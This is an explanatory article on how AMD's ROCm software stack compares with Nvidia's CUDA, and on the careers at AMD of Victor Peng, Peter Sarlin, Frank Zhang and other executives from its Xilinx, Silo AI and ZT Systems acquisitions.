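# AMD's AI software leaders and the executives who came with its AI acquisitions

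## How does AMD's AI software work, and why is Nvidia's CUDA hard to displace?

AMD (Advanced Micro Devices) is an American chip designer and Nvidia's main rival in general-purpose AI accelerators, the processors on which companies train and run AI models. Victor Peng of the chipmaker Xilinx, Peter Sarlin of the Finnish AI laboratory Silo AI, and Frank Zhang of the server maker ZT Systems joined AMD when it bought their companies. AMD's weak point in AI has been its software more than its chips, so judging what these executives brought requires understanding how that software works.

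On paper, AMD's hardware is roughly level with Nvidia's. *HipKittens* (Hu, Wadsworth and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Stanford, AMD and the University of California, San Diego, compares AMD's MI355X with Nvidia's B200. At 16-bit precision, the MI355X peaks at 2.5 quadrillion operations a second and the B200 at 2.2 quadrillion. The MI355X has 288 gigabytes of memory, compared with 180 for the B200, and both chips move data to and from memory at the same speed.

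### From PyTorch down to the chip

AMD and Nvidia both make GPUs (graphics processing units), which run thousands of small calculations at once. CUDA, Nvidia's proprietary platform for programming its GPUs, consists of extensions to C++, a compiler, libraries and tools. ROCm, which AMD first released in 2016, is the counterpart for AMD's GPUs. AMD's *What is ROCm?* describes it as "composed primarily of open-source software". AMD's data-center GPUs for AI are called Instinct.

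Matrix multiplication makes up most of the computation in a neural network, both in training (adjusting a model's parameters on data) and in inference (running the finished model). In PyTorch, a widely used open-source AI framework, a programmer places two matrices on a device called "cuda" and multiplies them with `y = x @ w`. The code is the same on an AMD GPU, including the device name. According to PyTorch's *HIP (ROCm) semantics* (2021), "rocm" and "hip" are not valid device names. PyTorch's developers deliberately reused Nvidia's vocabulary so that existing scripts need few or no changes.

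PyTorch then passes the multiplication to a math library, which is cuBLAS on Nvidia hardware and hipBLAS or hipBLASLt on AMD hardware. According to AMD's *ROCm Core SDK components*, hipBLAS is a thin layer that passes the call to rocBLAS, AMD's own library (or to cuBLAS, if the GPU is Nvidia's), while hipBLASLt offers a more flexible way to call matrix multiplications. Other neural-network operations, such as convolutions, go to cuDNN on Nvidia hardware and MIOpen on AMD hardware.

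These libraries hold kernels, small programs that each run one operation in parallel across the GPU. A good library needs many kernels for the same multiplication, because the fastest method depends on the sizes of the matrices, the number format and the GPU model. According to AMD's *ROCm Core SDK 10.2.0 release notes* (2026), hipBLASLt's catalog of solutions for the MI300 generation alone took up about 3.8 gigabytes on disk before AMD began leaving it compressed.

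A compiler turns each kernel into machine code. Nvidia's compiler is nvcc, and AMD's is amdclang++, which is based on the open-source compiler project LLVM. Vendors compile most library kernels before they ship them. Nvidia's compiler can also produce an intermediate code called PTX, which the driver translates for whichever Nvidia GPU is installed. AMD's compiler usually produces code that runs on only one GPU architecture. The runtime then queues the kernel, and the driver passes the work to the chip. AMD ships its driver separately from ROCm and promises in its *Compatibility matrix* that the two will work together if their versions are up to a year apart.

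| Layer | Nvidia | AMD |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | PyTorch | PyTorch |
| Matrix library | cuBLAS | hipBLAS and rocBLAS, hipBLASLt |
| Neural-network library | cuDNN | MIOpen |
| Communication between GPUs | NCCL | RCCL |
| Compiler | nvcc | amdclang++ |
| Runtime and driver | CUDA runtime, Nvidia driver | HIP and ROCr runtimes, amdgpu driver |

Large models need many GPUs. In a common form of training, each GPU processes part of the data, and then the GPUs add up their results before starting the next step. Nvidia's communication library, NCCL, does this on Nvidia hardware, and RCCL does it on AMD's. PyTorch also keeps the Nvidia name here, so a user on an AMD machine asks for "nccl" and gets RCCL.

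### HIP and the conversion of CUDA code

Someone who stays inside PyTorch may never notice which stack lies underneath. The trouble starts with programs that call CUDA directly, and AMD's answer to those is HIP, a programming interface in ROCm that closely mirrors CUDA's. Conversion is largely a matter of changing names:

```
cudaMalloc(&a, bytes);                             // Nvidia
hipMalloc(&a, bytes);                              // AMD

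cudaMemcpy(a, b, bytes, cudaMemcpyHostToDevice);   // Nvidia
hipMemcpy(a, b, bytes, hipMemcpyHostToDevice);     // AMD

scale<<<blocks, 256>>>(a);                         // the same on both
```

The first pair reserves memory on the GPU, the second copies data into it, and the last line starts a kernel named `scale` in blocks of 256 threads. The HIPIFY tools make the changes automatically. AMD's *Porting CUDA code to HIP* shows a scan of a 512-line Nvidia sample program. The tool finds 15 references to convert, three of them `cudaMalloc`, and raises no warnings. The converted program runs on an AMD GPU once it is recompiled.

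Some teams add AMD support without converting their source code. The developers of Octopus, a physics code that simulates electrons, used a list of simple substitutions that the compiler applies, according to *Extending the reach of real-space real-time TDDFT* (2026). Little else had to change because most HIP functions take the same arguments as their CUDA counterparts.

AMD's introduction to HIP, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, says that HIP is not a drop-in replacement for CUDA and that developers should expect some manual coding and tuning. ENCCS's *Porting Applications to HIP*, a set of older training slides, says the porting tools miss PTX code, build scripts, and code that assumes the hardware runs threads in groups of 32. The slides advise searching the source for "32" to catch such assumptions.

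### Why a program that runs may still run slowly

A GPU executes threads in groups of fixed size, and all threads in a group carry out the same instruction at the same time. On Nvidia GPUs, a group has 32 threads. AMD's specifications table lists 64 for every Instinct GPU up to the MI355X. The block of 256 threads in the example above is therefore split into eight groups on an Nvidia GPU and four on an MI355X.

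If one thread in a group has to take a long branch that the others skip, 31 threads wait for it on the Nvidia chip and 63 wait on the AMD chip. In a kernel with many branches, the same source code can therefore perform very differently on the two chips. Occasionally it also produces wrong results. AMD gives the example of a program that records a group's active threads in a 32-bit number, which has no room for the other 32 threads in an AMD group.

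Particle physicists ran into this with Awkward Array, a library for data in which every record has a different length. In *Bridging the Vendor Gap*, Osborne, Naumchyk and colleagues (2026) report that CUDA kernels ported line for line ran on AMD GPUs but lost a factor of five to ten in speed on irregular work. They attribute most of the loss to the 64-wide groups and the resulting pressure on registers, the small, fast storage next to the arithmetic units. Moving conditions out of inner loops, loading data in larger pieces and using fewer registers restored the speed. Standard CUDA advice is to merge two steps into one kernel, which usually helps on Nvidia GPUs, but splitting them was often better on AMD's. The paper's charts compare AMD GPUs with 128 CPU cores, not with Nvidia GPUs, so none of them shows the five-to-tenfold loss reported in the text. That loss also concerns scattered memory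 access, which is very different from the dense arithmetic of a large language model.

Dense arithmetic has a similar problem, but group size doesn't cause it. Fast Nvidia kernels often have some groups fetch data while others calculate. AMD's chips divide registers among the groups in advance, so the groups that fetch data hold registers they hardly use. Hu and colleagues tested kernels on a large 16-bit matrix multiplication on AMD hardware. Their best kernel that split the work this way reached 1,278 trillion operations a second, while one in which every group took turns at both jobs reached 1,610 trillion.

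AMD has since changed the group size. According to ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive*, the MI455X, the AI chip in the new MI400 series, works in groups of 32 like Nvidia's GPUs and only emulates groups of 64. Chips and Cheese's *Scrying the AMD GFX1250 LLVM Tea Leaves*, which drew on AMD's public compiler code before the launch, found that 32 was the only mode, and its *AMD’s Instinct MI455X* confirmed the switch afterwards. The change should make CUDA code easier to carry over, but many kernels that AMD and its customers tuned for 64 need to be rechecked. The register problem may well persist, since Chips and Cheese found that the chip cannot reassign registers between groups while a kernel runs.

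### What CUDA's advantage consists of

Nvidia released CUDA in 2007, about a decade before ROCm. That head start matters because good kernels take a long time to write, even for Nvidia's own chips. Hu and colleagues note that two years passed between the release of Nvidia's H100 and the first open-source kernels that ran attention, the central operation of a language model, at the chip's full speed. A new generation of chips makes part of this work obsolete, but the libraries' structure and their maintainers' experience remain useful.

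That time went into the libraries. AMD has them too, but a handful of experts write its fastest kernels in assembly, the most laborious way to program a chip, so they cover the popular operations first. The quality drops sharply for other operations. In late 2025, AMD's own library ran the training step of one common kind of attention at 30 percent of the best speed available on the MI355X, and PyTorch's version ran it at 24 percent. Users with ordinary models don't notice this, but a single neglected kernel may slow down an entire unusual model.

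Developers' habits are harder to measure. Osborne and colleagues describe a "CUDA-first culture" in their field, in which people wrote kernels, ran automatic tests and published benchmarks for CUDA. They call this a reasonable choice when nearly every GPU system available to physicists was Nvidia's. It stopped being reasonable when several of the largest supercomputers, including El Capitan and Frontier, arrived with AMD chips, but by then the tools had been built for Nvidia's.

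Nvidia supports CUDA on both its consumer cards and its data-center GPUs, so a student can learn it on a gaming laptop and later run the same code on a cluster.

Researchers usually write new code for the hardware and tools they already use. ThunderKittens, a Stanford toolkit that makes fast kernels easier to write, ran only on Nvidia GPUs, as did the C++-based toolkits that came after it. *HipKittens*, the AMD version, appeared about a year and a half after ThunderKittens. Anyone who wants to try a new method the week it appears will usually need an Nvidia GPU.

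Much of CUDA's advantage matters less to a buyer with its own kernel engineers. A company that runs a few models on tens of thousands of identical GPUs does not need software that also runs on gaming laptops, and it rewrites research code anyway. Its engineers can write the missing library kernels, and a large enough discount on the chips can make up for the salaries and months this takes. That cost may also be falling. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding*, reports Anthropic's claim that its model Claude cut the work of bringing the MI355X into use from up to twelve months to about three days. Such a buyer still depends on AMD for a reliable compiler and driver. A university group or a small company has no such engineers, so CUDA keeps nearly all of its advantage there.

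Compilers such as Triton help both kinds of buyer. Triton is an open-source language, originally from OpenAI, in which a programmer describes operations on whole blocks of a matrix in Python-like code. The compiler works out the threads and machine instructions for both AMD and Nvidia GPUs, so the programmer doesn't have to choose between groups of 32 and 64 threads. But the resulting code can be slower. Hu and colleagues got up to three times the performance of Triton's 16-bit matrix multiplication on AMD GPUs, partly because Triton does not let the programmer control registers. Their own toolkit suggests a compromise, in which the block-level commands carried over from Nvidia to AMD but the methods underneath had to be reworked.

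Andrew Dieckman, who runs AMD's data-center GPU business, said in July 2026 that he hardly discusses CUDA with customers any more, because they work in higher-level frameworks that hide it. The Chinese outlet 快科技 reported the remark in *NVIDIA最深的护城河要凉！AMD放言：CUDA已不值一提* (2026) and pointed out AMD's commercial interest. Companies that depend heavily on CUDA are also less likely to be in talks with AMD, so the customers Dieckman hears from are a skewed sample.

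### Open source and compatibility, and what they cost

AMD's strategy for competing with CUDA has two parts. First, it publishes most of ROCm's source code and, since moving to a build system named TheRock, also assembles its releases in the open. Customers can read the libraries, repair them and add kernels without waiting for AMD, which suits large buyers with engineers to spare. This openness has limits, since AMD's manual for one chip omits the order in which threads read shared memory, and the *HipKittens* team had to write a program to discover it. Second, AMD keeps HIP close to CUDA so that it can draw on code that others wrote for Nvidia.

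Compatibility has the larger drawback because Nvidia decides what AMD has to be compatible with. When Nvidia adds a function to CUDA, programs that use it do not convert until AMD writes a counterpart. HIP also never matches CUDA exactly. For instance, the two number their versions differently, so PyTorch warns developers that a routine check for a recent CUDA version can keep AMD GPUs from running code they could handle. Nvidia's influence extends to AMD's chips, as the MI455X adds ways of coordinating threads that Chips and Cheese matches to features Nvidia had first. Easy conversion also gives developers little reason to write for HIP from the start, so CUDA remains their first choice.

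AMD also made ROCm harder to adopt by officially supporting few GPUs for many years. Most were data-center models, so people with ordinary Radeon graphics cards often could not rely on it. Adding a GPU takes work because AMD normally compiles and tunes for each architecture separately, but support has expanded. AMD's *ROCm 7.2.0 release notes* (2026) announced support for the Radeon RX 7700 in January, and by November ROCm 10.2.0 covered many Ryzen laptop processors. That release supported the newest AI hardware less well. The table of Instinct drivers in AMD's notes ends at the MI355X, and the MI455X appears only in entries on libraries and profiling tools, under its compiler code name.

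## What did Victor Peng do at AMD, and who leads its AI software now?

Victor Peng led AMD's AI strategy from 2023 until he retired in August 2024. Vamsi Boppana, who had worked under him at Xilinx, now heads the AI Group, which is responsible for AI software and the Instinct business. Anush Elangovan, who leads AI software and has become the public face of ROCm, came from Nod.ai, a small compiler company that AMD bought during Peng's tenure. Most of the improvements that outside developers noticed came after Peng left, but several of the people behind them joined AMD while he was there.

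### From graphics chips to Xilinx

Peng trained as an electrical engineer and worked at Digital Equipment Corporation, SGI and MIPS Technologies before his first spell at AMD, which Bloomberg (2024) dates from 2005 to 2008. According to CRN's *AMD President, AI Strategy Leader Victor Peng To Retire*, he joined AMD when it bought the graphics company ATI. That purchase was in 2006, so Bloomberg's 2005 start date probably includes his time at ATI. He ran silicon engineering for the graphics group, and his team also worked on game consoles and CPU chipsets.

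In 2008 he moved to Xilinx, the largest maker of FPGAs, which are chips whose circuits customers can reconfigure after manufacture. He spent 14 years there, becoming chief executive in January 2018. BigDATAwire's *People to Watch 2024* (2024) credits him with raising Xilinx's market share and taking it into data centers, where it sold accelerator cards as well as chips.

AMD completed its roughly $49 billion purchase of Xilinx in February 2022. Peng returned to AMD as president of the new Adaptive and Embedded Computing Group, which combined Xilinx with AMD's embedded processors. SemiAccurate's *More on AMD’s 2022 Analyst Day* (2022) welcomed the combination, mainly because the two product lines could share software.

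Sources disagree on when Peng became president of AMD as a whole. AMD (2024) dates his presidency from February 2022, while a biography published by his current employer, PsiQuantum (2026), puts it a year later. Most likely, he was president of only the embedded group for the first year. That group sold mostly to industrial, communications and automotive customers, so he was responsible for AMD's AI work as a whole for well under two years.

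### What Xilinx brought to AI

Xilinx's main AI hardware was the AI Engine, an array of small processors that each have their own memory. Data can flow from one processor to the next, whereas a GPU repeatedly fetches data from a large shared memory and writes results back. This saves energy because moving data often uses more energy than calculating with it. The design suits steady streams of data such as video or radio signals.

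AMD named the combination of the AI Engine and Xilinx's FPGA circuitry XDNA. In a June 2022 announcement reproduced by Planet 3DNow!, AMD said it planned to put XDNA into Ryzen processors from 2023. It did so, and the AI Engine became the part of Ryzen AI laptop chips that runs neural networks. AMD's Instinct data center GPUs instead do their matrix arithmetic in units from AMD's own graphics line. Xilinx's best-known AI design therefore helped AMD in laptops and embedded devices but did little for it in the data center, where AMD competes with Nvidia for AI training and large-scale inference.

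Xilinx also had inference software. Its Vitis tools let programmers use Xilinx chips without designing circuits, and an AI version took a trained model, reduced the precision of its numbers and compiled it for those chips. BigDATAwire lists Vitis among Peng's achievements as chief executive, while AMD's *More About Salil*, a biography of the Xilinx executive Salil Raje, credits Raje with developing and launching it. Because the software was built to run trained models on Xilinx hardware, it could not supply the training libraries or fast GPU kernels that ROCm lacked.

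The managers probably mattered more to AMD's data-center AI business than the technology did. Boppana joined Xilinx in 2008 after co-founding the start-up Zenasis Technologies. According to Kisaco Research's *Vamsi Boppana*, he led the development of Xilinx's Versal chips, ran the group responsible for its adaptive and AI products, and then was the executive sponsor of Xilinx's integration into AMD. Ramine Roane, who had managed software and AI products at Xilinx, later took charge of AI product management at AMD, according to his RAISE Summit biography. Raje stayed with the embedded business, which he still runs.

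### The AI Group under Peng

Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, announced on the company's May 2, 2023 earnings call that AMD had brought AI teams from across the company "into a single organization under Victor Peng" (AllMind, *Q1 2023 Advanced Micro Devices Inc Earnings Call*, 2023). The group took over AMD's AI hardware strategy and had to build a complete set of software, including libraries, models and frameworks, for all of AMD's products. By 2024 Peng was running the data-center GPU business as well as the embedded business he already had.

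Xilinx was already bringing in substantial revenue for AMD by then, though mostly outside AI. The embedded segment had record revenue of $1.6 billion that quarter, according to MarketBeat's *Advanced Micro Devices Q1 2023 Earnings Call Transcript* (2023). That was more than twice AMD's revenue from PC processors, a market then in a deep slump.

Peng's main idea for software was to unify AMD's separate AI tools. The company had ROCm for GPUs, a library for running neural networks on CPUs, and Vitis for Xilinx chips. At AMD's analyst day in June 2022, Peng presented a plan to combine them so that developers could move a model between AMD's chips without learning new tools. The plan followed from the breadth of AMD's range, which The Register's *AMD’s AI strategy* (2022) described as covering everything from small devices to the cloud. Customers who wanted only a few thousand data-center GPUs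 had less to gain, because they needed ROCm to work well regardless of how well the software for laptops and cars worked. In October 2023, AMD (2023) still described the "Unified AI" stack as in development.

Peng publicly promoted open software as AMD's answer to CUDA. When Su presented the MI300X in June 2023, Peng introduced the software and said ROCm would "bring together an open AI software ecosystem", as SiliconANGLE (2023) reported. He appeared with Soumith Chintala, the founder of PyTorch, to discuss the collaboration between ROCm and PyTorch, according to PyTorch's *AMD’s Journey to Openness and Performance* (2023). PyTorch was a sensible partner because most of its users don't deal with CUDA directly, but this helps AMD only if PyTorch runs reliably on its chips.

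For a long time AMD did not do enough to make sure of that. PyTorch's developers run automatic tests on each change to its code, to catch anything it breaks. Patel, Chen and Nishball (2025), in *AMD 2.0*, an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, report that in December 2024 none of those tests ran on an MI300X. By then AMD had been selling the chip for a year, and a year and a half had passed since Peng shared a stage with PyTorch's founder. Peng had retired, but he had been in charge for most of the time in which AMD could have added the chips.

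Peng deserves only part of the credit for the MI300 generation. HotHardware's *AMD Details Zen 4 EPYC CPU And CDNA 3 GPU Roadmaps* shows that its architecture was already on AMD's public roadmap in June 2022, almost a year before Su created the AI Group. Peng's role was to bring the product to market and organize the software effort around it.

### The software companies AMD bought

AMD made two small software purchases in 2023. The first, in August, was Mipsology, a French company whose software ran neural networks on FPGAs. Mipsology had long worked with Xilinx, so the deal strengthened the business Peng had brought to AMD.

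Nod.ai, which AMD finished buying in October, was more important for GPUs. Its engineers, who joined the AI Group, were major contributors to two open-source compiler projects, Torch-MLIR and IREE. Torch-MLIR translates a PyTorch model into a form that other compilers can work on, and IREE turns such a model into code for a particular chip. Such compilers can help AMD work around its shortage of kernel experts. AMD expected the software to speed up deployment on chips from Instinct GPUs to laptop processors, and promised that Nod.ai's projects would remain community-driven.

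AMD kept buying companies after Peng left. It acquired the compiler company Brium in June 2025 and the inference software company MK1 that November. In August 2026 it agreed to buy Taalas, which makes specialized inference chips, and has since completed the purchase. *AMD Completes Acquisition Of MK1 To Strengthen High-Speed AI Inference Capabilities* (Chowdhry, 2025) reported that MK1's team also joined the AI Group. The two larger deals, for Silo AI and ZT Systems, closed in August 2024 and March 2025. ZT's designers joined Forrest Norrod's Data Center Solutions unit instead of the AI Group, according to AMD (2025).

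### Peng's retirement and the succession

On July 22, 2024, AMD announced that Peng, then 64, would retire on August 30 and advise the company until then. Su thanked him for integrating and expanding the embedded business and for leading AI strategy across the company. She also said that AMD had become the leading supplier of FPGAs under him, although Xilinx already held that position before AMD bought it. She did not mention ROCm or Instinct. That may mean little in a short farewell, but Peng did have a longer record in the embedded business.

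AMD divided Peng's responsibilities between Boppana and Raje instead of naming a new president. Both had reported to Peng and now reported directly to Su. Boppana, who already ran AI software and planned AI hardware, also took over the Instinct business. He now led both the chips and their software, as Peng had, but without also having to run the embedded business.

The main AI posts below Su in December 2026, with Raje's for comparison, are as follows.

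| Executive | Background | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Vamsi Boppana | Xilinx, joined AMD in 2022 | AI Group, including AI software and Instinct |
| Anush Elangovan | Nod.ai, joined AMD in 2023 | AI software |
| Nazar Zaidi | AMD processor engineer since 2016 | AI solutions engineering, within the AI Group |
| Jeff Wittich | Ampere Computing, joined AMD in December 2026 | Data-center GPU business, under Boppana |
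| Salil Raje | Xilinx, joined AMD in 2022 | Embedded business, outside the AI Group |

AMD announced the newest appointment, Wittich's, on December 2, 2026. TechPowerUp's *AMD Appoints Jeff Wittich to Lead Data Center GPU Business* reproduces the release in full. Wittich had been co-chief executive of Ampere, which designs server processors, and before that spent 15 years at Intel, where his work included Xeon server chips and cloud platforms. At AMD he will lead the product side of Instinct and work with customers and engineers to carry out the roadmap. His experience is in selling processors to large cloud companies, so his appointment changes little about who runs ROCm.

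The roles of the other GPU executives are somewhat unclear. Andrew Dieckmann was running the data-center GPU business as recently as July, but AMD's announcement did not mention him. AMD's *More About Nazar* also describes Zaidi as responsible for the "growth and success" of the Instinct line, which overlaps with Wittich's job. Presumably Zaidi will handle the engineering and Wittich the business, but AMD has not said how they will divide the work.

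### Elangovan and the developers

Elangovan became prominent in early 2025. In December 2024, SemiAnalysis published a harsh account of trying to use AMD's software, backed by dozens of bug reports. Patel and his co-authors say that Su contacted them within hours, heard their findings the next morning and accepted that ROCm had many gaps. In January, AMD set up a developer relations team led by Elangovan, who was almost its only member for some months. He answered questions on GitHub and social media himself and collected complaints about bugs.

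By April 2025, AMD had supplied MI300X GPUs for PyTorch's automatic tests, including tests that track speed as well as correctness. It had also published instructions for outsiders to repeat its benchmark results, and sent two MI300X machines to George Hotz, a well-known programmer who wanted to write his own software for them. AMD had at first offered him only remote access. In June it opened a cloud service where developers could try its GPUs.

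Patel and colleagues attribute much of this to their own article. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but the timing supports them and the tests are public. It is harder to establish how much Elangovan did personally. He gave developers someone to complain to who could get things fixed, but Su had also changed the company's priorities, and AMD was now willing to pay for test machines it had previously been reluctant to fund.

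He could not solve every problem from that position. In the same analysis, Patel and colleagues judged that AMD needed at least 20 more developer relations engineers. They also found that AMD paid AI software engineers much less than Nvidia, partly because it compared its salaries with those at firms such as Cisco and Juniper. Some engineers who had turned AMD down said the work felt like copying features Nvidia had finished two years earlier. AMD's programmers were also short of GPUs, with fewer than a twentieth of Nvidia's total.

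By November 2025 Elangovan was promoting "ROCm everywhere", a program to give developers the same experience on a laptop as on a supercomputer, according to Computer Weekly's *AMD pushes for open ecosystem to challenge Cuda dominance*. ROCm 7 had just widened support for Windows and consumer graphics cards. The program is close to Peng's goal of unified software, but it starts from ROCm and extends it to more machines. Starting from ROCm is probably better for competing with CUDA, since Nvidia has long offered students the same experience across machines.

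Elangovan, who had risen from vice president to corporate vice president by July 2026, then presented a set of tools called ROCm.AI. AMD released it in August with ROCm 10. One part, AMD Skills, supplies coding assistants such as Claude Code and Codex with AMD's instructions for installing, converting and debugging software. Another part, a command-line program, installs ROCm, runs models and can restore an earlier version if an update causes problems. It works on Windows and Linux, but AMD released it as a preview, and official support for ROCm 10 itself was still to come.

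The third part, Hyperloom, addresses the shortage of kernel experts more directly. It is an AI agent that measures where a model spends its time, rewrites the slow code, and checks that the new version is faster and still gives correct results. According to AMD (2026), this can take hours, where specialists used to need weeks. If it works that well on unusual models, it would help the users AMD has served worst. Elangovan's old company used compilers to work on the same problem, so this is one link between the acquisitions made during Peng's time and what AMD offers developers now.

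### Peng at PsiQuantum

Peng returned to running a company on February 10, 2026, when he became interim chief executive of PsiQuantum, a Palo Alto company building quantum computers that work with light. Its co-founder Jeremy O'Brien became executive chairman while the company looked for a permanent chief executive. By November, at least some accounts, including *AMD plans to invest in PsiQuantum as they team up on quantum* (Popa, 2026), called Peng chief executive without the word "interim".

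That article reports an agreement of November 12, 2026, under which AMD plans to invest an undisclosed sum in PsiQuantum. The two companies will also design the conventional computing systems that large quantum computers need. Quantum computers make frequent errors, and ordinary chips have to detect and correct them during a calculation. PsiQuantum already used Versal chips, the Xilinx line whose development Boppana led, and it will add AMD's Instinct GPUs, server processors and ROCm.

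Peng's history with AMD may have made the deal easier, but PsiQuantum also had technical reasons to choose AMD, whose programmable chips it was already using. PsiQuantum has not committed to AMD alone. In 2025, before Peng took over, it announced a broad partnership with Nvidia that also covers quantum computing.

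## What did AMD gain from Silo AI and ZT Systems, and what became of Peter Sarlin and Frank Zhang?

Silo AI brought AMD a few hundred specialists who built AI systems for large companies and had trained language models on AMD's GPUs. ZT Systems brought engineers who design complete racks of servers, which AMD needed for Helios, its first rack-scale AI system. Neither founder's job at AMD lasted long. Sarlin had left by March 2026 and now chairs two start-ups. Zhang's main task was to help sell ZT's factories, which AMD finished doing in October 2025.

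### Silo AI's business

Sarlin co-founded Silo AI in Helsinki in 2017. He has a doctorate in machine learning and has worked at the European Central Bank and the International Monetary Fund, according to *Peter Sarlin*, a profile by the Slush conference. Silo AI built AI that other businesses used in their products and internal operations. Its customers included Allianz, Philips, Rolls-Royce and Unilever. It also had its own platform for language models, SiloGen.

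On July 10, 2024, AMD (2024) announced that it would buy Silo AI for about $665 million in cash, and completed the purchase that August. Sarlin continued to run the company as a unit of the AI Group, reporting to Vamsi Boppana. When the deal closed, Boppana said he expected the team's expertise and software to "directly improve the experience for customers" (AMD, 2024).

Buying Silo AI made most sense as a way to serve customers such as insurers and manufacturers, which usually lack the engineers to adapt models to AMD's chips. Silo AI's staff could do that work for them.

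### What Poro showed about AMD's hardware

Silo AI had also trained large models on AMD GPUs, which few companies had tried. It used LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland with nearly 3,000 GPU nodes, each containing four AMD MI250X chips. The best documented of these models is Poro 34B, which Silo AI built with the University of Turku and other Finnish institutions. *Poro 34B and the Blessing of Multilinguality* (Luukkonen, Burdge et al., 2024) describes its training.

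Poro has 34 billion parameters and was trained on one trillion tokens, or pieces of words. Fewer than six million people speak Finnish as their first language, and the team had only 32 billion usable tokens of Finnish text. It repeated that text four times, which brought Finnish to about 13 percent of the training data. Slightly more than half was English, and about a third was computer code. The team also added about eight billion tokens of sentences paired with their translations, to help the model connect English and Finnish.

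This worked well for Finnish. Poro averaged 66 percent on a set of Finnish tests, compared with 53 percent for Meta's Llama 33B and 50 percent for the best earlier model trained only on Finnish. In English, it scored 51 percent to Llama's 60. These scores support training on a mix of languages, but they don't measure the quality of AMD's chips, since the same training on Nvidia GPUs should produce much the same model.

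The training run is better evidence about the hardware. It used 512 MI250X GPUs in 128 nodes. Each GPU consists of two chips that software treats as separate devices, so the program had 1,024 devices to manage. It spread each copy of the model over eight devices, the number in one node, and trained 128 copies at the same time on different text. Luukkonen and colleagues found that combining the copies' results after each step took very little time.

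They report a speed of 174,378 tokens a second. At that speed, a trillion tokens would take about 66 days without interruptions. The GPUs together performed about 49,600 trillion operations a second, or 97 trillion each, which is a quarter of the MI250X's theoretical peak of 383 trillion at 16-bit precision. Some of the work was probably repetition, because the team saved memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them later.

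The software took extra effort because most open-source programs for training language models were written mainly for Nvidia's GPUs. The team used a version of one of them, Megatron-DeepSpeed, with kernels converted from CUDA to ROCm. Researchers had introduced that version for an earlier family of Finnish models, so it was not Silo AI's work alone. Training Poro showed that AMD's GPUs and ROCm could handle a fairly large model across hundreds of chips. The team ran the training on a public supercomputer and did not compare speed or cost with Nvidia's GPUs, so the project did not establish whether AMD's were as fast or as cheap to use.

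Silo AI and its university partners also used LUMI to train Viking, a family of models for the Nordic languages. Pekka Manninen of CSC, the Finnish center that hosts LUMI, said Silo AI had worked extensively with his staff to optimize the machine's software for training. AMD's engineers could use this experience because they had to find and fix similar problems for other customers.

### Silo AI inside AMD

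Silo AI's later work is hard to separate from that of the rest of the AI Group, but its name still appears in at least one AMD product. *AAI 2026* (2026), AMD's announcement of its new products that July, includes a speed test of the MI350P, an Instinct card that fits into existing servers. AMD ran the test with a software package called "silogenai", named after Silo AI's old platform. The package contains Meta's Llama 3.3 70B model, ready to run on an Instinct GPU.

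Nvidia offers similar packages called NIM, which AMD used for the Nvidia side of its test. They suit companies that want to run a model without choosing libraries and settings themselves. Silo AI's customers before the purchase were companies like these, so its team may have contributed more to such packages than to ROCm's compilers and kernels. Almost two years after the purchase, AMD's package was still at test version 0.12.

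### Sarlin after AMD

Sarlin was still chief executive of AMD Silo AI when he spoke at a Munich conference in mid-January 2026, according to DLD's *Peter Sarlin*. His CV in Zalando's *Prof Dr Peter Sarlin* (2026), dated March, lists his time there as ending in 2026, so he stayed for about a year and a half after the sale. It is unclear who runs the unit now.

Sarlin's CV also shows that he founded two companies, QuTwo and NestAI, in 2025, while still running the AMD unit. He chairs both. NestAI develops AI for physical machines such as unmanned vehicles. QuTwo sells software that simulates how a company's calculations could move from ordinary computers to quantum computers. Sarlin started QuTwo with Kuan Yen Tan, a co-founder of the quantum computer maker IQM, according to The Quantum Insider's *After $655 Million Exit, Silo AI Founder Leads Quantum Startup Launch* (the figure in the headline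 should be $665 million). Victor Peng also went into quantum computing after AMD, and his company builds quantum computers.

Sarlin compares quantum computing with the early years of modern AI, when access to GPUs mattered as much as new algorithms. He expects a gradual change, with companies using both conventional and quantum computers for years, and thinks they should start preparing now. QuTwo uses the same argument to attract customers. Companies would gain little from preparing early if their calculations turn out not to suit quantum computers.

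In Munich, Sarlin argued that Europe should build AI in industries where it is already strong, rather than only use AI made elsewhere. Silo AI's work for European manufacturers fits that argument, because such companies have specialized data and know what their customers need. His own career also shows how difficult it is for Europe to become independent in AI. He trained his best-known models on chips designed by AMD, an American company, and then sold AMD Silo AI, which AMD called Europe's largest private AI lab.

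### Why AMD bought a server maker and sold its factories

Zhang founded ZT Systems and was its chief executive. The company designed and built servers for hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centers. AMD announced the purchase, valued at $4.9 billion, in August 2024 and completed it on March 31, 2025.

AMD had mostly sold Instinct GPUs as components, and server makers such as Dell and Supermicro designed machines around them. Designing those machines becomes harder when dozens of GPUs have to work together on one model. The cables between the GPUs have to be short and fast, and so many chips in one cabinet need a lot of power and usually liquid cooling. If rack designers start only when the chip is finished, customers have to wait. Nvidia was already designing racks and chips together, so AMD needed people who could do the same.

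AMD had much less use for ZT's factories. Dell, HPE, Lenovo and Supermicro all sell servers with AMD's chips, and they would have had reason to favor Nvidia if AMD had begun competing with them for orders. AMD therefore said from the start that it would seek a buyer for the manufacturing business. The disadvantage is that AMD depends on other companies to build its racks on time.

When the acquisition closed, AMD announced that Zhang would become senior vice president of ZT Manufacturing and would help sell the business. Doug Huang, who had been ZT's president, got a longer-term job as senior vice president of Data Center Platform Engineering, leading the design teams and the engineers who help customers install the systems. Both men reported to Forrest Norrod, the head of AMD's data-center unit.

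In May 2025, AMD agreed to sell the factories to Sanmina, an American contract manufacturer (AMD, 2025). Sanmina also became AMD's preferred partner for the first production runs of new racks, when engineers work out how to assemble and test a design. AMD therefore has access to its former factories without owning them. The sale closed on October 27, 2025, which left Zhang without a business to run at AMD. AMD did not mention him when it announced the closing (AMD, 2025), so it is unclear whether he went to Sanmina with the factories.

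### What the design teams cost

At the announced values, AMD paid $4.9 billion for ZT and sold its factories to Sanmina for $3 billion. Up to $450 million of the sale price depends on conditions the acquired business has to meet after the sale. The design teams therefore seem to have cost AMD $1.9 billion if Sanmina pays the full price, or $2.35 billion if it pays only the fixed part.

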